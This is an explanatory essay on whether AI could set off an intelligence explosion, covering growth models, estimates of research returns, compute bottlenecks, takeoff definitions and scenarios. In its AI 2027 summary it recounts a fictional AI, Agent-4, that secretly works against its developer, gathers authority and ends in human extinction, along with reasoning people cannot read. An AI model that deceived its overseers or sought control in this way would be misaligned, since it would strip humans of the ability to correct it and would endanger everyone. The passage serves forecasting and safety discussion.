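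Chalmers thinks disinclination and active prevention are the most likely of these obstacles to stop a runaway, though he doubts that prevention could work indefinitely. When he discussed prevention with cadets and staff at the West Point military academy, they agreed that the US government would not try to prevent AI+ because a foreign power might then build it first, which is much the same reason Vinge gave. The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013) considers disaster the more serious possibility, since human life may end long before any singularity. His view is consistent with Chalmers's conclusion, which applies only if no disaster intervenes. This qualification makes Chalmers's argument easier to defend but less useful as a forecast, because a forecaster still has to estimate how likely the defeaters are.

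### What evidence can now settle

In 2010 Chalmers said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades. Nobody could test any of his premises then, but parts of them can be tested now. Tests can show whether a system matches an average person at a given task. They can't show whether it is as intelligent as an average person overall, because that depends on how heavily we weigh skills such as mathematics and video editing against each other. Whether machine learning can go beyond the human level is largely an empirical question, and in parts of mathematics it already has.

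The proportionality thesis is only partly testable. Researchers can try to measure how much AI contributes to its own next generation, as METR did at Anthropic, but a single measurement is local, the same problem Thorstad raised in Turing's case. They can't get evidence about the fortieth generation unless AI development reaches it. They also can't determine by experiment what should count as a 10% gain in intelligence, or how far beyond people a machine must be to count as AI++.

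## When the feedback accelerates and when it fades

In economists' models of the loop, the quantity that grows is the efficiency of AI software. "Software" here covers everything about an AI system except the chips, including its architecture, training method and data. If a new training method reaches last year's performance with half the computing power, software efficiency has doubled. The loop accelerates if each doubling comes sooner than the last when AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips.

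Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, illustrate this with an imaginary AI that writes one research paper a month. Two papers are enough to double its efficiency, so after two months the same chips can run two such AIs. If the second doubling takes 6 papers and the third takes 18, the three doublings last 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress fades. If the second takes 3 papers and the third 4.5, the doublings last 2, 1.5 and about 1.1 months, and progress accelerates. Ideas get harder to find in both cases. But because the workforce doubles each time, progress accelerates if the work needed for each doubling grows by less than a factor of two, and fades if it grows by more.

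### The growth equation

Let *A* be the level of software and *R* the research effort, meaning the amount of research that goes on per month. Leaving out a constant that only sets the units, the standard equation, which goes back to a 1995 model of economic growth by Charles Jones, is

*dA/dt* = *R* × *A*^(1 − β)

Here β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Dividing both sides by *A* gives a growth rate of *R*/*A*^β. If β is zero, a research team of constant size improves software by the same percentage every month. If β is positive, the percentage shrinks as software improves, and the team must keep growing to hold it constant.

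The same equation gives the returns to research, *r*. Summing it over time shows that total research to date is proportional to *A*^β, so software is proportional to total research raised to the power 1/β. Each doubling of total research therefore doubles software 1/β times, which means *r* = 1/β.

While people do the research, *R* depends on how many researchers companies hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed stock of chips, *R* is proportional to *A*, because software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips do twice as much research. Substituting this into the equation makes *dA/dt* proportional to *A*^(2 − β). This is the general growth equation given earlier, with *p* = 2 − β, so growth is hyperbolic if β is below 1 and slower than exponential if β is above 1. In terms of *r*, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and fades if it is below 1.

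Better software may also make each AI researcher cleverer, not just cheaper to run. Eth and Davidson count an improvement in ability as one doubling if it adds as much research output as doubling the number of copies would. This keeps the equation simple but makes *A* hard to measure, because nobody yet knows how many copies of an ordinary model one brilliant model is worth.

In the equation so far, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. Economists often replace *R* with *R*^λ, and *r* is then λ/β. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) calls λ the "stepping-on-toes parameter", since a value below 1 means that researchers duplicate some of each other's work.

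### A worked example

Suppose AI takes over all the research, hardware stays fixed, and the first doubling of software takes six months. Each doubling needs 2^(1/*r*) times as much work as the last, but the workforce is twice as large, so it takes 2^(1/*r* − 1) times as long.

| *r* | Length of each doubling relative to the last | First three doublings (months) | Time to ten doublings, about a thousandfold | Time to infinity |
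|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.71 | 6, 4.2, 3.0 | 20 months | about 20 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6, 5.3, 4.8 | 38 months | about 55 months |
| 1 | 1 | 6, 6, 6 | 60 months | never |
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 6, 8.1, 10.9 | 27 years | never |

At *r* = 2, successive doublings take 6 months, 4.2 months, 3.0 months and so on, so infinitely many fit into about 20 months. At *r* = 0.7, the tenth doubling is a generation away. The threshold matters less if *r* is close to it. The first three doublings take 16 months at *r* = 1.2 and 18 months at *r* = 1, a difference an observer could easily attribute to chance.

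The infinity is not a realistic forecast. At *r* = 2, the twentieth doubling would take about six hours and the thirtieth eleven minutes, which is hardly long enough to test an idea. Eth and Davidson also point out that a fixed set of chips can run only a finite number of different programs, so there is a best one, and *r* must fall to zero as software approaches it.

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use "intelligence explosion" for capabilities that literally become infinite in finite time. Their more useful term is "self-sustaining acceleration", meaning growth that speeds up without any extra people or chips. It could last for two doublings or for twenty. For example, if half the cost of running a system comes from a component that AI cannot improve, cutting the other half to zero only doubles overall efficiency, so the acceleration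 is brief.

Eth and Davidson think AI software is probably far from the best possible. They estimate that a person's learning from birth to about thirty takes roughly 10^24 operations, while training the largest AI systems of early 2025 took nearly 10^26. If that is right, training could become about a hundred times more efficient, or between six and seven doublings, before it even matched a human brain. But estimates of the brain's computing power are very rough.

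A feedback loop that fades can also start fast. Eth and Davidson suppose that the first doubling might take only a month, because companies could run millions of automated researchers at once. With *r* at 0.7, software would still improve about thirtyfold in the first ten months, but by then a single doubling would take more than three months.

### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI does any research, by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast research effort has grown. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, which measured effort in image recognition by counting the people who wrote relevant papers. The median estimate for image recognition was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. For other kinds of software the central estimates were 0.8 (computer chess), 1.1 (linear programming), 1.6 (reinforcement learning) and 3.5 (programs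 that solve logical puzzles).

They then adjust these figures by judgement. Improvements made after the main training, such as better prompting and tools, might double *r*, and so might gains in ability that efficiency measures miss. This gives a range of roughly 1 to 4. Hardware was never constant in the historical data, and assuming that it is lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2. The geometric midpoint of that range is 1, so the estimate doesn't settle whether progress would accelerate or fade. Eth and Davidson put the probability of a software-only explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that AI has automated the research, hardware stays constant and society does not intervene.

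Later work has not reduced this uncertainty much. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) estimates *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. Its ranges also include values above and below 1, and it describes the data on research inputs and outputs as very imperfect. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) uses a more detailed model, but it draws heavily on the same 2024 estimates as Eth and Davidson's paper, so agreement between those two papers is not independent evidence about *r*.

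In 2026, the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas estimated a model of recursive self-improvement and concluded that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. They also showed that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the one before, even though progress has sped up. Both findings make an explosion less likely. But ideas are getting harder to find, in the usual sense of the phrase, whenever β is above 0, while the loop fades only if β is above 1, assuming no penalty for parallel work.

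Computer chips show how wide that gap can be. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured an eighteenfold rise in the research behind Moore's law, or about four doublings. Chip density doubled about 21 times, which implies an *r* of around 5. Davidson's estimates for hardware are 5 to 7, though he and Eth warn that these may be too high, since factories also improved through practice and larger scale.

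Some economists dispute the general finding too. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* describes a study by Fort and co-authors, which used more than four decades of data on firms and found that, if anything, firms now get more ideas per dollar of research. This evidence covers business in general, and AI software could easily be an exception in either direction.

### Researchers and experiments

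All the estimates for AI come from years in which computing power rose steeply, so part of the apparent return to adding researchers may come from the added computing power. AI companies use a lot of it for experiments. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development compute in 2024 for final training runs, and the rest for experiments. A thousand times as many researchers would not achieve much if they had to share the same computers.

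How much they would achieve depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace experiments. If *L* is research labour, *E* is compute for experiments, and both start at 1 with equal weight, economists usually write research effort as

*R* = (½*L*^*s* + ½*E*^*s*)^(1/*s*), where *s* = 1 − 1/σ

If *L* grows a thousandfold while *E* stays fixed, research effort rises 266-fold at σ = 2. At σ = 1, where the formula becomes the square root of *L* × *E*, it rises 32-fold. At σ = 0.5 it almost doubles, and no amount of extra labour can raise it further than that. At σ = 0 the extra researchers add nothing. A σ below 1 therefore caps what AI can achieve by adding researchers, even if *r* is high.

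At σ = 1 there is no ceiling, but the feedback accelerates only if *r* is higher. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses this form for technology in general and gives cognitive labour a weight of 0.7, based on its share of research and development spending. If physical inputs stay fixed, effort then grows only as *A*^0.7, so *r* must exceed 1/0.7, or about 1.4. For AI the weight may be lower. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. At that weight, *r* would have to exceed 3.

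Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from how AI companies combined staff and compute as relative prices changed. Their baseline model implies that the two are strong substitutes, in which case compute need not hold back the loop. Their other model, which allows for experiments that have to grow along with the largest AI systems, puts σ close to zero, which would make compute a bottleneck. These opposite results come from the same companies, which is presumably why Cunningham and colleagues call the study inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu themselves say that poor data on research compute and wages limit the analysis.

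The disagreement is about how large an experiment has to be. Eth and Davidson note that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments every year. They add that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. If small experiments remain this informative, labour can largely replace compute. But they admit that if the best systems become much larger, tests on small systems may no longer reveal much about them.

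There is some evidence that new training methods help more at large scale. In a 2025 study discussed by Cunningham and colleagues, Gundlach and colleagues found that training methods had improved 2.5-fold a year at the scale of the largest models but only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. In the worst case, new methods bring no benefit until companies have the chips to exploit them, and software research on fixed hardware stops producing gains. However, researchers may have found methods that suit large systems because they expected to have large systems. With a fixed stock of chips, they would have looked for different ones.

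Cunningham and colleagues suggest that AI companies could settle much of this by giving research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper method would be to ask managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

Companies are also unlikely to hold compute fixed if AI is earning them money. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) finds that two other feedback loops can help automated research overcome diminishing returns. Progress in one field of research, such as chip design, raises productivity in others, and higher economic output pays for more research. These loops could sustain an acceleration that software alone cannot, but they are slower because they depend on factories and markets.

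### Training time

A new method does not help with research until someone has trained a model that uses it, and training the most powerful models can take months. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) treats this delay as one of three quantities that govern the feedback loop, along with its strength and the rising difficulty of further progress.

If training always took two months, there could be at most six generations a year. The improvement from each generation to the next might still grow, so progress could accelerate, but it could not reach infinity at any date. The hyperbolic pattern also requires training runs to keep getting shorter.

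Eth and Davidson think training runs could get shorter as efficiency improves. A thirtyfold gain in efficiency, for example, might be split between training a system ten times larger and finishing in a third of the time. If the first run takes two months and each later one takes 90% as long as the last, any number of runs fits into 20 months. If each takes 75% as long, they fit into eight months. Gains used to shorten training cannot also be used to increase ability, so each run improves the software less than it otherwise would. Davidson estimates that retraining would make the period from the first fully automated research to superhuman AI between one and three times as long. On this view, training time delays an explosion but does not prevent it, unless the gains are too small to both shorten training and increase ability.

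Some methods, such as better prompting, tools and brief fine-tuning, would avoid the delay because they don't need a long training run. No one knows whether they can sustain progress for long.

### Many agents in parallel

The standard model also relies on a growing number of AI researchers. As software improves, a fixed set of chips can run more of them, but the extra researchers have to be of some use. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam (2026) predicts AI progress that is rapid by the standards of nearly any other technology, but no sudden explosion. In a second post, Naam examines what large numbers of agents add.

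He finds that they mainly add speed. Agents that work on separate problems get through them faster, but adding agents to one hard problem soon helps very little. The clearest evidence from larger teams suggests gains that are logarithmic or worse. Under logarithmic returns, going from 10 agents to 100 adds as much as going from 100 to 1,000. These returns are too weak to sustain the loop for any positive β, because the growth rate depends on the logarithm of *A* divided by *A*^β, which eventually falls as *A* grows.

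The models that predict an explosion assume far larger gains from adding researchers. Eth and Davidson assume in their illustration that twice as many researchers write twice as many papers. Chan and colleagues, in a 2026 paper that Naam discusses, assume that doubling research labour raises the rate of software improvement about 2.6 times, which corresponds to a λ of nearly 1.4.

Naam also cites figures from OpenAI, whose researchers came to use 124 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) per person while running only 1.6 times as many experiments. If experiments grew as a power of tokens, the exponent would be about 0.1, and doubling the number of experiments would take about a thousand times as many tokens. But the extra tokens may have improved the experiments rather than added more, and a shortage of compute could have limited how many were run anyway.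 The figures show that a large rise in AI activity can bring a small rise in one kind of output, but they don't measure λ.

His evidence on hard problems matters for the loop only under certain conditions. AI research consists of many problems, and Naam grants that independent jobs can scale in proportion to the number of agents. But he expects a self-sustaining loop to need repeated conceptual breakthroughs, the hard problems on which adding agents helps least. If steady small improvements are enough, his results matter much less. Historical estimates of *r* also include the duplication of effort among human researchers, so Naam's results lower *r* only if AI copies duplicate each other's work more than people do. Eth and Davidson expect less duplication, since copies can share information more easily. But copies of one model could all have the same ideas. If their λ were half that of human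 researchers, an *r* of 1.4 would fall to 0.7.

OpenAI used about 10,000 agents at once to solve the Navier–Stokes problem, the Millennium Prize problem mentioned earlier. As Naam says, that number doesn't measure what the additional agents contributed. Repeating the attempt with 100 agents would be more informative than the original success.

### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues ask whether the loop could already sustain itself while people still do much of the research. They multiply three quantities: how much software improves with research, how much AI ability improves with software, and how much research improves with AI ability. If the product is above 1, progress accelerates without extra people or chips.

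For the first, they use a value of 1, since software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the second, they use the Epoch Capabilities Index, where doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points. The third is almost unknown, so they calculate how large it would have to be for one doubling of software efficiency to lead to the next. Each point on the index would have to raise research productivity by about 15%, so that 4.5 points would roughly double it.

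Cunningham and colleagues then roughly estimate the actual figure. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had found no clear benefit from AI in engineering work. Anthropic's engineers have since reported that a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9% per point, so doubling software makes research only about one and a half times as productive. They conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough", though they appear to be strengthening.

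On these figures, the loop would need to be about 1.8 times as strong to sustain itself. Naam estimates that it would need to be roughly 5 to 10 times as strong. Much of the difference between the two estimates probably comes from the fourfold gain, which the engineers reported themselves and which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely an overestimate. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. With these gains, the same calculation shows that the loop would need to be about 3.5 to 7 times as strong, which overlaps with Naam's range.

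The calculation is also sensitive to its other inputs. The tripling of software efficiency comes from a 2024 study that covered only pre-training. Anson Ho of Epoch AI has since estimated a tenfold yearly gain across the whole process of building a model. With that figure and the other inputs unchanged, the threshold falls to about 7% a point, and the generous estimate of 9% would exceed it. Research inputs have probably also grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would raise the threshold again. Their conclusion seems more likely right than wrong, but revising a single input could reverse it.

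A feedback loop below the threshold can still speed up progress considerably. For example, METR guesses that AI accounts for most of a recent acceleration at Anthropic, but the loop could still fade if the company stopped adding people and chips.

Even if the loop is weak today, *r* could still be above 1. The standard model assumes that AI does all the research, so research effort doubles whenever software does. By Cunningham and colleagues' figures, a doubling of software now raises research effort by at most half, because people still do part of the work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* distinguishes two effects of better software: more AI research per chip, and a smaller share of tasks that only people can do. If every task is necessary, the last few that only people can do hold back all the others, and the loop could strengthen abruptly when AI learns to do them.

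## How a runaway might unfold

The same growth equation fits very different histories, because it does not specify who or what does the research. In his essay of 2000, Broderick described several routes to a Spike. By late 2026 some had come much further than others:

- Self-improving AI: computers become capable enough, through ordinary commercial development, to take over their own design. At the leading companies AI already does a growing share of the research, under human direction.
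- Augmented humans: implants or drugs make people more intelligent, and those people design better implants and drugs. Existing implants let some paralysed people move a cursor or speak through a computer, but none makes a healthy person cleverer.
- Uploaded minds: engineers scan a brain in enough detail to run it as a program. In 2024 the FlyWire consortium published the wiring of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion, and a wiring diagram is not yet a working mind.
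- A networked intelligence: people and computers together form something cleverer than any member. The internet has connected billions of people without doing this. Teams of AI agents, like the 10,000 that OpenAI set to work on the Navier–Stokes problem, come closer.
- Nanotechnology: tiny machines assemble products atom by atom, including copies of themselves and extremely powerful computers. Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler of this kind.
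- Biotechnology: genetic changes produce more intelligent people. Doctors can now treat sickle-cell disease by editing genes, but intelligence depends on a great many genes with tiny effects, and each generation needs about two decades to grow up.
- A "seed" AI: programmers write a modest program expressly to understand and rewrite itself, as the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed. Today's leading systems did not start this way. Developers train them on data and cannot read their workings line by line.

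Attention has focused on AI that does AI research because it is the only route whose product already helps make the next version, whereas a better brain scanner does not design scanners. Software experiments also take hours or weeks, while implants need clinical trials. AI companies can also earn money at each step. The other routes may even depend on this one. Broderick (2004), in *Racing toward the spike*, thought that uploading might first require human-level AI and medical nanotechnology, and so guessed a date of 2040 or 2050.

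### Software, chips and factories

AI could improve more than its own software. Forethought, an Oxford research institute that studies the impact of AI, distinguishes three feedback loops. In the first, AI improves its own algorithms and data, and the improvements apply to every chip in use almost at once. As the last section described, the computing power available for experiments and the time it takes to train new models limit the speed of this loop. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, Tom Davidson of Forethought estimated in March 2025 that it would most likely compress three years of AI progress into one year, and possibly as many as ten.

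In the second feedback loop, AI also improves chip technology, so the same factories produce more computing power. A new design helps only after engineers have tested it and a factory has made the chips, and advanced chips typically take months to make. New designs don't improve the chips already in data centres, so the benefit spreads only as fast as companies replace those chips or add new ones.

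The third feedback loop covers the whole industrial chain, with AI and robots building mines, power stations, chip factories and more robots. Its speed depends on how long the chain takes to reproduce itself, and a large chip factory alone now takes years to build. But this loop relies less on new ideas than the other two. If a robot workforce builds a second one of equal size, capacity doubles even if no design has improved. Growth can continue this way until land, energy or raw materials run short.

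The software feedback loop would probably start before the slower ones, but it would be harder to see, because a company can hide changes to its training methods far more easily than a hundred chip factories.

### Fast and slow takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed measuring takeoff by its effect on the world economy. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. It is fast if the one-year doubling comes without an earlier four-year doubling. If the two periods could overlap, every fast takeoff would also count as slow.

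World output grows by about 3% a year and takes about 23 years to double. To double in four years, it would have to grow by 19% a year, so even a slow takeoff would be faster than anything in economic history. Suppose that growth in the four years before the first one-year doubling is 10%, 20%, 30% and 50%. Output more than doubles over those four years, to 2.6 times its starting level, so the takeoff is slow. If growth is instead 3%, 4%, 8% and 30%, output rises by only half, and the takeoff is fast.

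The disagreement is largely about what weaker AI can do. Christiano expects that AI slightly too weak to cause an explosion will already be very useful, and that businesses will already be using it. People who expect a fast takeoff think that the last missing abilities make most of the difference, or that businesses adopt AI more slowly than it improves. Both sides could agree on when superintelligence will arrive and still disagree about the years before it. Christiano's criterion can settle that disagreement afterwards, but it would give little warning, because figures for world output arrive months late and AI could change a great deal before they moved.

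### AI 2027

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes one possible runaway almost month by month. Daniel Kokotajlo once worked at OpenAI, and Eli Lifland leads the all-time ranking of a forecasting contest run by the research organisation RAND. They and three co-authors drew on trend extrapolations and about 25 tabletop exercises. The scenario centres on a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent.

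OpenBrain concentrates on AI that can speed up AI research. The scenario measures this speedup with a progress multiplier. At a multiplier of 3, the company makes as much algorithmic progress in one week as it would in three weeks without AI, including the time experiments take.

| Date in the story | Multiplier | What brings it about |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 1.5 | Agent-1 helps engineers write code |
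| January 2027 | 3 | Agent-2 is almost as good as the best research engineers, and each human researcher manages a team of AIs |
| March 2027 | 4 | Agent-3 automates coding completely |
| June 2027 | 10 | Copies of Agent-3 work as a company within the company, with their own managers |
| August 2027 | 25 | AI surpasses people at every cognitive task in AI research |
| September 2027 | 50 | 300,000 copies of Agent-4, each better at AI research than any person, think at 50 times human speed |

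Two inventions in March 2027 produce Agent-3. With the first, OpenBrain lets its language model pass thousands of numbers to its next reasoning step instead of a piece of a word. A piece of a word can carry only about 17 bits of information. The numbers may carry over a thousand times as much, but people cannot read them. The second invention is a training cycle. The company uses a great deal of computing power to get better answers, by letting the model think for longer or by running many copies and keeping the best results. It then trains a new model to reach those answers directly, and repeats the process with that model.

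Coding is automated first because computers can check code. Research taste takes longer, and in January 2027 Agent-2 has about as much as an OpenBrain scientist at the 25th percentile. Once coding is automated, the company can quickly build training exercises for the missing skills. In these exercises, a thousand copies of the AI receive chips and a research problem, and they score higher for more impressive results.

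The story allows for bottlenecks. In March, Agent-3 does the work of 50,000 of the best human coders, each sped up 30 times, but research as a whole goes only four times faster. In June this multiplier reaches 10, but overall progress is only about five times faster, because algorithms account for only about half of AI progress and computing power still grows at its usual pace. The multiplier also measures only the speed of research, not how much progress is possible. If human researchers would reach hard limits in five to ten years, AIs working a hundred times faster would reach them in 18 to 37 days.

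The fiftyfold speed-up is a strong assumption. By September the copies of Agent-4 supply as much thinking time as 15 million people. If OpenBrain started with 1,500 researchers, a figure chosen for illustration, its research labour has risen 10,000-fold. By the formula in the last section, with experiments held fixed, a fiftyfold speed-up then requires an elasticity of substitution between thinking and experiments of about 0.94. If the true value is lower, Agent-4's better judgement could make up some of the difference, but the scenario still depends on thinking replacing experiments fairly easily.

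Kokotajlo and colleagues date each milestone by estimating how long people alone would need to reach it from the previous one, and then how much AI would shorten the work. This method gives March 2027 for a superhuman coder and December 2027 for superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task. They think progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to five times slower or faster than they describe, so that year's progress might take as little as ten weeks or as long as five years.

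In September 2027, tests suggest that Agent-4 is secretly working against the company. A whistleblower leaks the evidence in October, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4 while DeepCent is only two months behind. The scenario then branches depending on how the committee votes.

In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 works out how its own network functions and rewrites much of it as readable code. The result, Agent-5, resembles Yudkowsky's seed AI, but it appears at the end of the process rather than the start. Agent-5 serves Agent-4's goals, while executives and officials come to rely on it and give it more and more authority. In 2028 the United States and China open special economic zones in which AI directs the building of factories. By the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month, and the robot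 economy could double in about a year without outside trade. Present-day car manufacturing lends the estimate some support, since a car factory makes roughly its own weight in cars in under a year. The American and Chinese AIs then arrange a peace under which one jointly designed AI replaces them both. In mid-2030 the new AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. OpenBrain cuts the shared memory that copies of Agent-4 use to coordinate, brings in outside experts, catches the copies contradicting one another and shuts Agent-4 down. Its successor, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read. It speeds up research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4, but by February 2028 a later version has reached 200-fold. The slowdown therefore delays superintelligence by a few months. Humanity survives and begins to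 settle the solar system, though a small committee of executives and officials controls the AIs. Rodriguez and Cox describe this alternative to extinction as an irreversible concentration of power.

The slowdown also depends on OpenBrain's lead over other American companies, which is three to nine months in the scenario. In a later variant, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, two American rivals are only one month behind. OpenBrain could then lose first place if it paused for as long as it does in the original story.

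Both endings are almost certainly fast takeoffs by Christiano's criterion, because world output grows at fairly ordinary rates until late 2027. The nine months from superhuman coder to superintelligence fall between Vinge's two categories, far longer than the hours or days of a hard takeoff but shorter than the years of a soft one.

When they published *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues presented 2027 as the single most likely year for human-level AI, though their median dates were later. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), a podcast interview, Lifland says that they wanted the story to be as plausible as possible for its level of detail, since vague statements are more likely to be true but detailed ones make better hypotheses. Adding details makes the whole story much less likely to be correct. Ten independent details that are each 80% likely have only an 11% chance of all being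 correct. It is therefore more useful to test the story's speed-ups than the theft of Agent-2 by Chinese spies or the 6–4 vote. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) puts the real world's speed-ups about five months ahead of the story in November 2026.

### An economy of emulated minds

Robin Hanson describes a runaway in which no machine has to be smarter than a person. It starts with uploaded minds, which he calls emulations, or "ems". One trained em can become a million trained workers as soon as there are computers to run them.

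Because ems are cheap to copy, their wages would fall. Suppose an em earns 50 dollars an hour and costs one dollar an hour to run. Anyone who owns a copy, including the em itself, can profit by making another until competition pushes the wage down to about a dollar. Broderick quotes Hanson's conclusion that the typical copy would earn close to "subsistence", which for an em means the cost of its computing. But Hanson adds that people who limit their own copying could turn an initial nest egg into "fabulous wealth" and leave their few descendants very rich.

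In *The Age of Em* (2016), Hanson suggests that such an economy might double every few weeks. Most of the growth would come from more workers and more computers, as in Forethought's third feedback, and ems could direct that work far faster than humans could. This would very probably count as a fast takeoff, unless ems stayed expensive long enough for the economy to double over four years first.

An economy like this rapidly multiplies its workforce, but it becomes an intelligence explosion only if the ems improve their own design. Hanson's argument depends on the ems staying recognisably human, so that the ordinary economics of wages and competition apply. Broderick doubts that they would. He thinks that ems, being software, might rewrite themselves and link their minds directly with others, which "looks like a recipe for a Spike". If he is right, Hanson has described only an early stage.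 The larger obstacle to the em scenario is that AI may automate most of the work long before anyone can emulate a person.

### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, by the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, examines the effects of AI on all of science and technology. It begins by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 compressed into a decade. People land on the moon in 1929, four years after the first nonstop flight across the Pacific. About 200 days separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first atomic test. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. But people would not speed up along with the technology, so MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second comparison in which the century takes its normal time but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

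They then estimate how much research such a decade would require. Historically, the research workforce has grown 4% a year while productivity has grown about 1.25% a year. To make progress ten times faster immediately, research effort would have to jump by a factor of about 21.5. The factor is more than ten because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. Ideas would also become harder to find ten times faster than before, so effort would then have to grow by 40% a year, or about 29-fold over the decade. Together, the two increases multiply research effort by roughly 620, which is nearly one doubling a year.

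The paper's conservative scenario far exceeds a century of progress in a decade. It assumes that once AI matches human researchers, companies can no longer enlarge their training runs, and better AI does not speed up its own improvement. Algorithms still become 2.5 times as efficient each year, and the computing power that runs AI researchers doubles. Together they multiply research effort by five each year, or about ten-million-fold in a decade, which in the paper's model yields over 300 years of progress. A century of progress in a decade therefore does not require an intelligence explosion.

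The weakest step in the argument is from more thinking to more technology, because research also needs laboratories, trials and time. MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that mathematics and simulation could advance rapidly even if medicine did not, and that AI could plan each physical experiment very carefully. The first reply keeps the average rate of progress high, but changes what people would understand by a century of progress. The second is stronger, since abundant AI thinking would make it worthwhile to extract far more from every experiment. But when they test a more pessimistic model, in which progress grows with the logarithm of research effort, the ten-million-fold rise only just produces a tenfold acceleration, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case is then no longer clear.

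Such a decade would be spectacular, but it would not meet either half of Christiano's test. Productivity growth of 1.25% a year multiplies output per worker about 3.5-fold over a century. Compressed into ten years, that is about 13% a year, which doubles output per worker every five and a half years. Investment in new machines would raise growth further, perhaps enough for a four-year doubling, but a one-year doubling would need something more.

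### What an observer would see first

Outsiders would notice the runaway in *AI 2027* late because it happens mostly inside one company, which keeps its best models to itself for months. Early on, they might see the company's researchers managing AIs instead of writing code, or its models improving faster than its spending on chips would explain. They would have more warning of an economy based on brain emulations, since working copies of mouse brains would presumably come before copies of human ones. Once human emulations arrived, wages would fall in any job they could do, and the price of computing would rise. If a century of progress were compressed into a decade, mathematics and computer science would advance faster than drug development and particle physics, and the price of laboratory space and equipment would climb as AIs produced more ideas than people could test.

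All three histories assume that a copy of a skilled worker costs little more than the computer it runs on, and that the copies can do nearly all intellectual work. They also assume that no war or law stops the copies, although *AI 2027* does depict the decision about whether to stop them. The histories differ most on whether the machines must keep getting better at improving themselves. If returns to software research prove too low, the acceleration in *AI 2027* fades during 2027. Hanson's economy and the conservative version of the century in a decade could still grow by copying workers, because neither depends on that feedback.

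## Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

AI already does a great deal of the work at the companies that develop it, and few people there doubt that it saves them time. It is less clear whether the saved time makes the models improve faster. People often confuse four figures: the share of code that AI writes, the productivity of the researchers who use it, the rate at which models improve, and the part of that rate due to AI. AI could write nearly all of a company's code while its models improved no faster than before.

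### From code to progress

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged into its shared software in May 2026. This share does not show how much work Claude saved, because some of the code may be longer than a person would have written, and people would not have bothered to write some of it. The volume of code is a little more informative. Anthropic says its contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, concludes from this figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher gets done, if each line is as good and as concise as before, but others at METR disagree.

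Eight times the code means much less than eight times the research if only coding has sped up. If coding and all other work count equally, research output rises by a factor of 2.8, the square root of eight. If coding counts for a third, output doubles. If half the new lines are padding, these factors fall to 2 and 1.6.

"Productivity" is ambiguous, and Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* defines it strictly as serial labour acceleration. A fourfold acceleration means that Anthropic would be indifferent between keeping its AI and having technical employees who, without it, worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings and thinking as well as coding. By that standard, Redwood considers it very unlikely that Claude Mythos Preview achieved the fourfold gain Anthropic's engineers reported.

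Even a real gain of that size would not make models improve four times as fast, because progress also depends on computing power. If progress speeds up, AI may be only part of the reason. Suppose models improve twice as fast as before, and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. Without AI they would still improve 1.2 times as fast as before, so AI raises the pace by about two-thirds.

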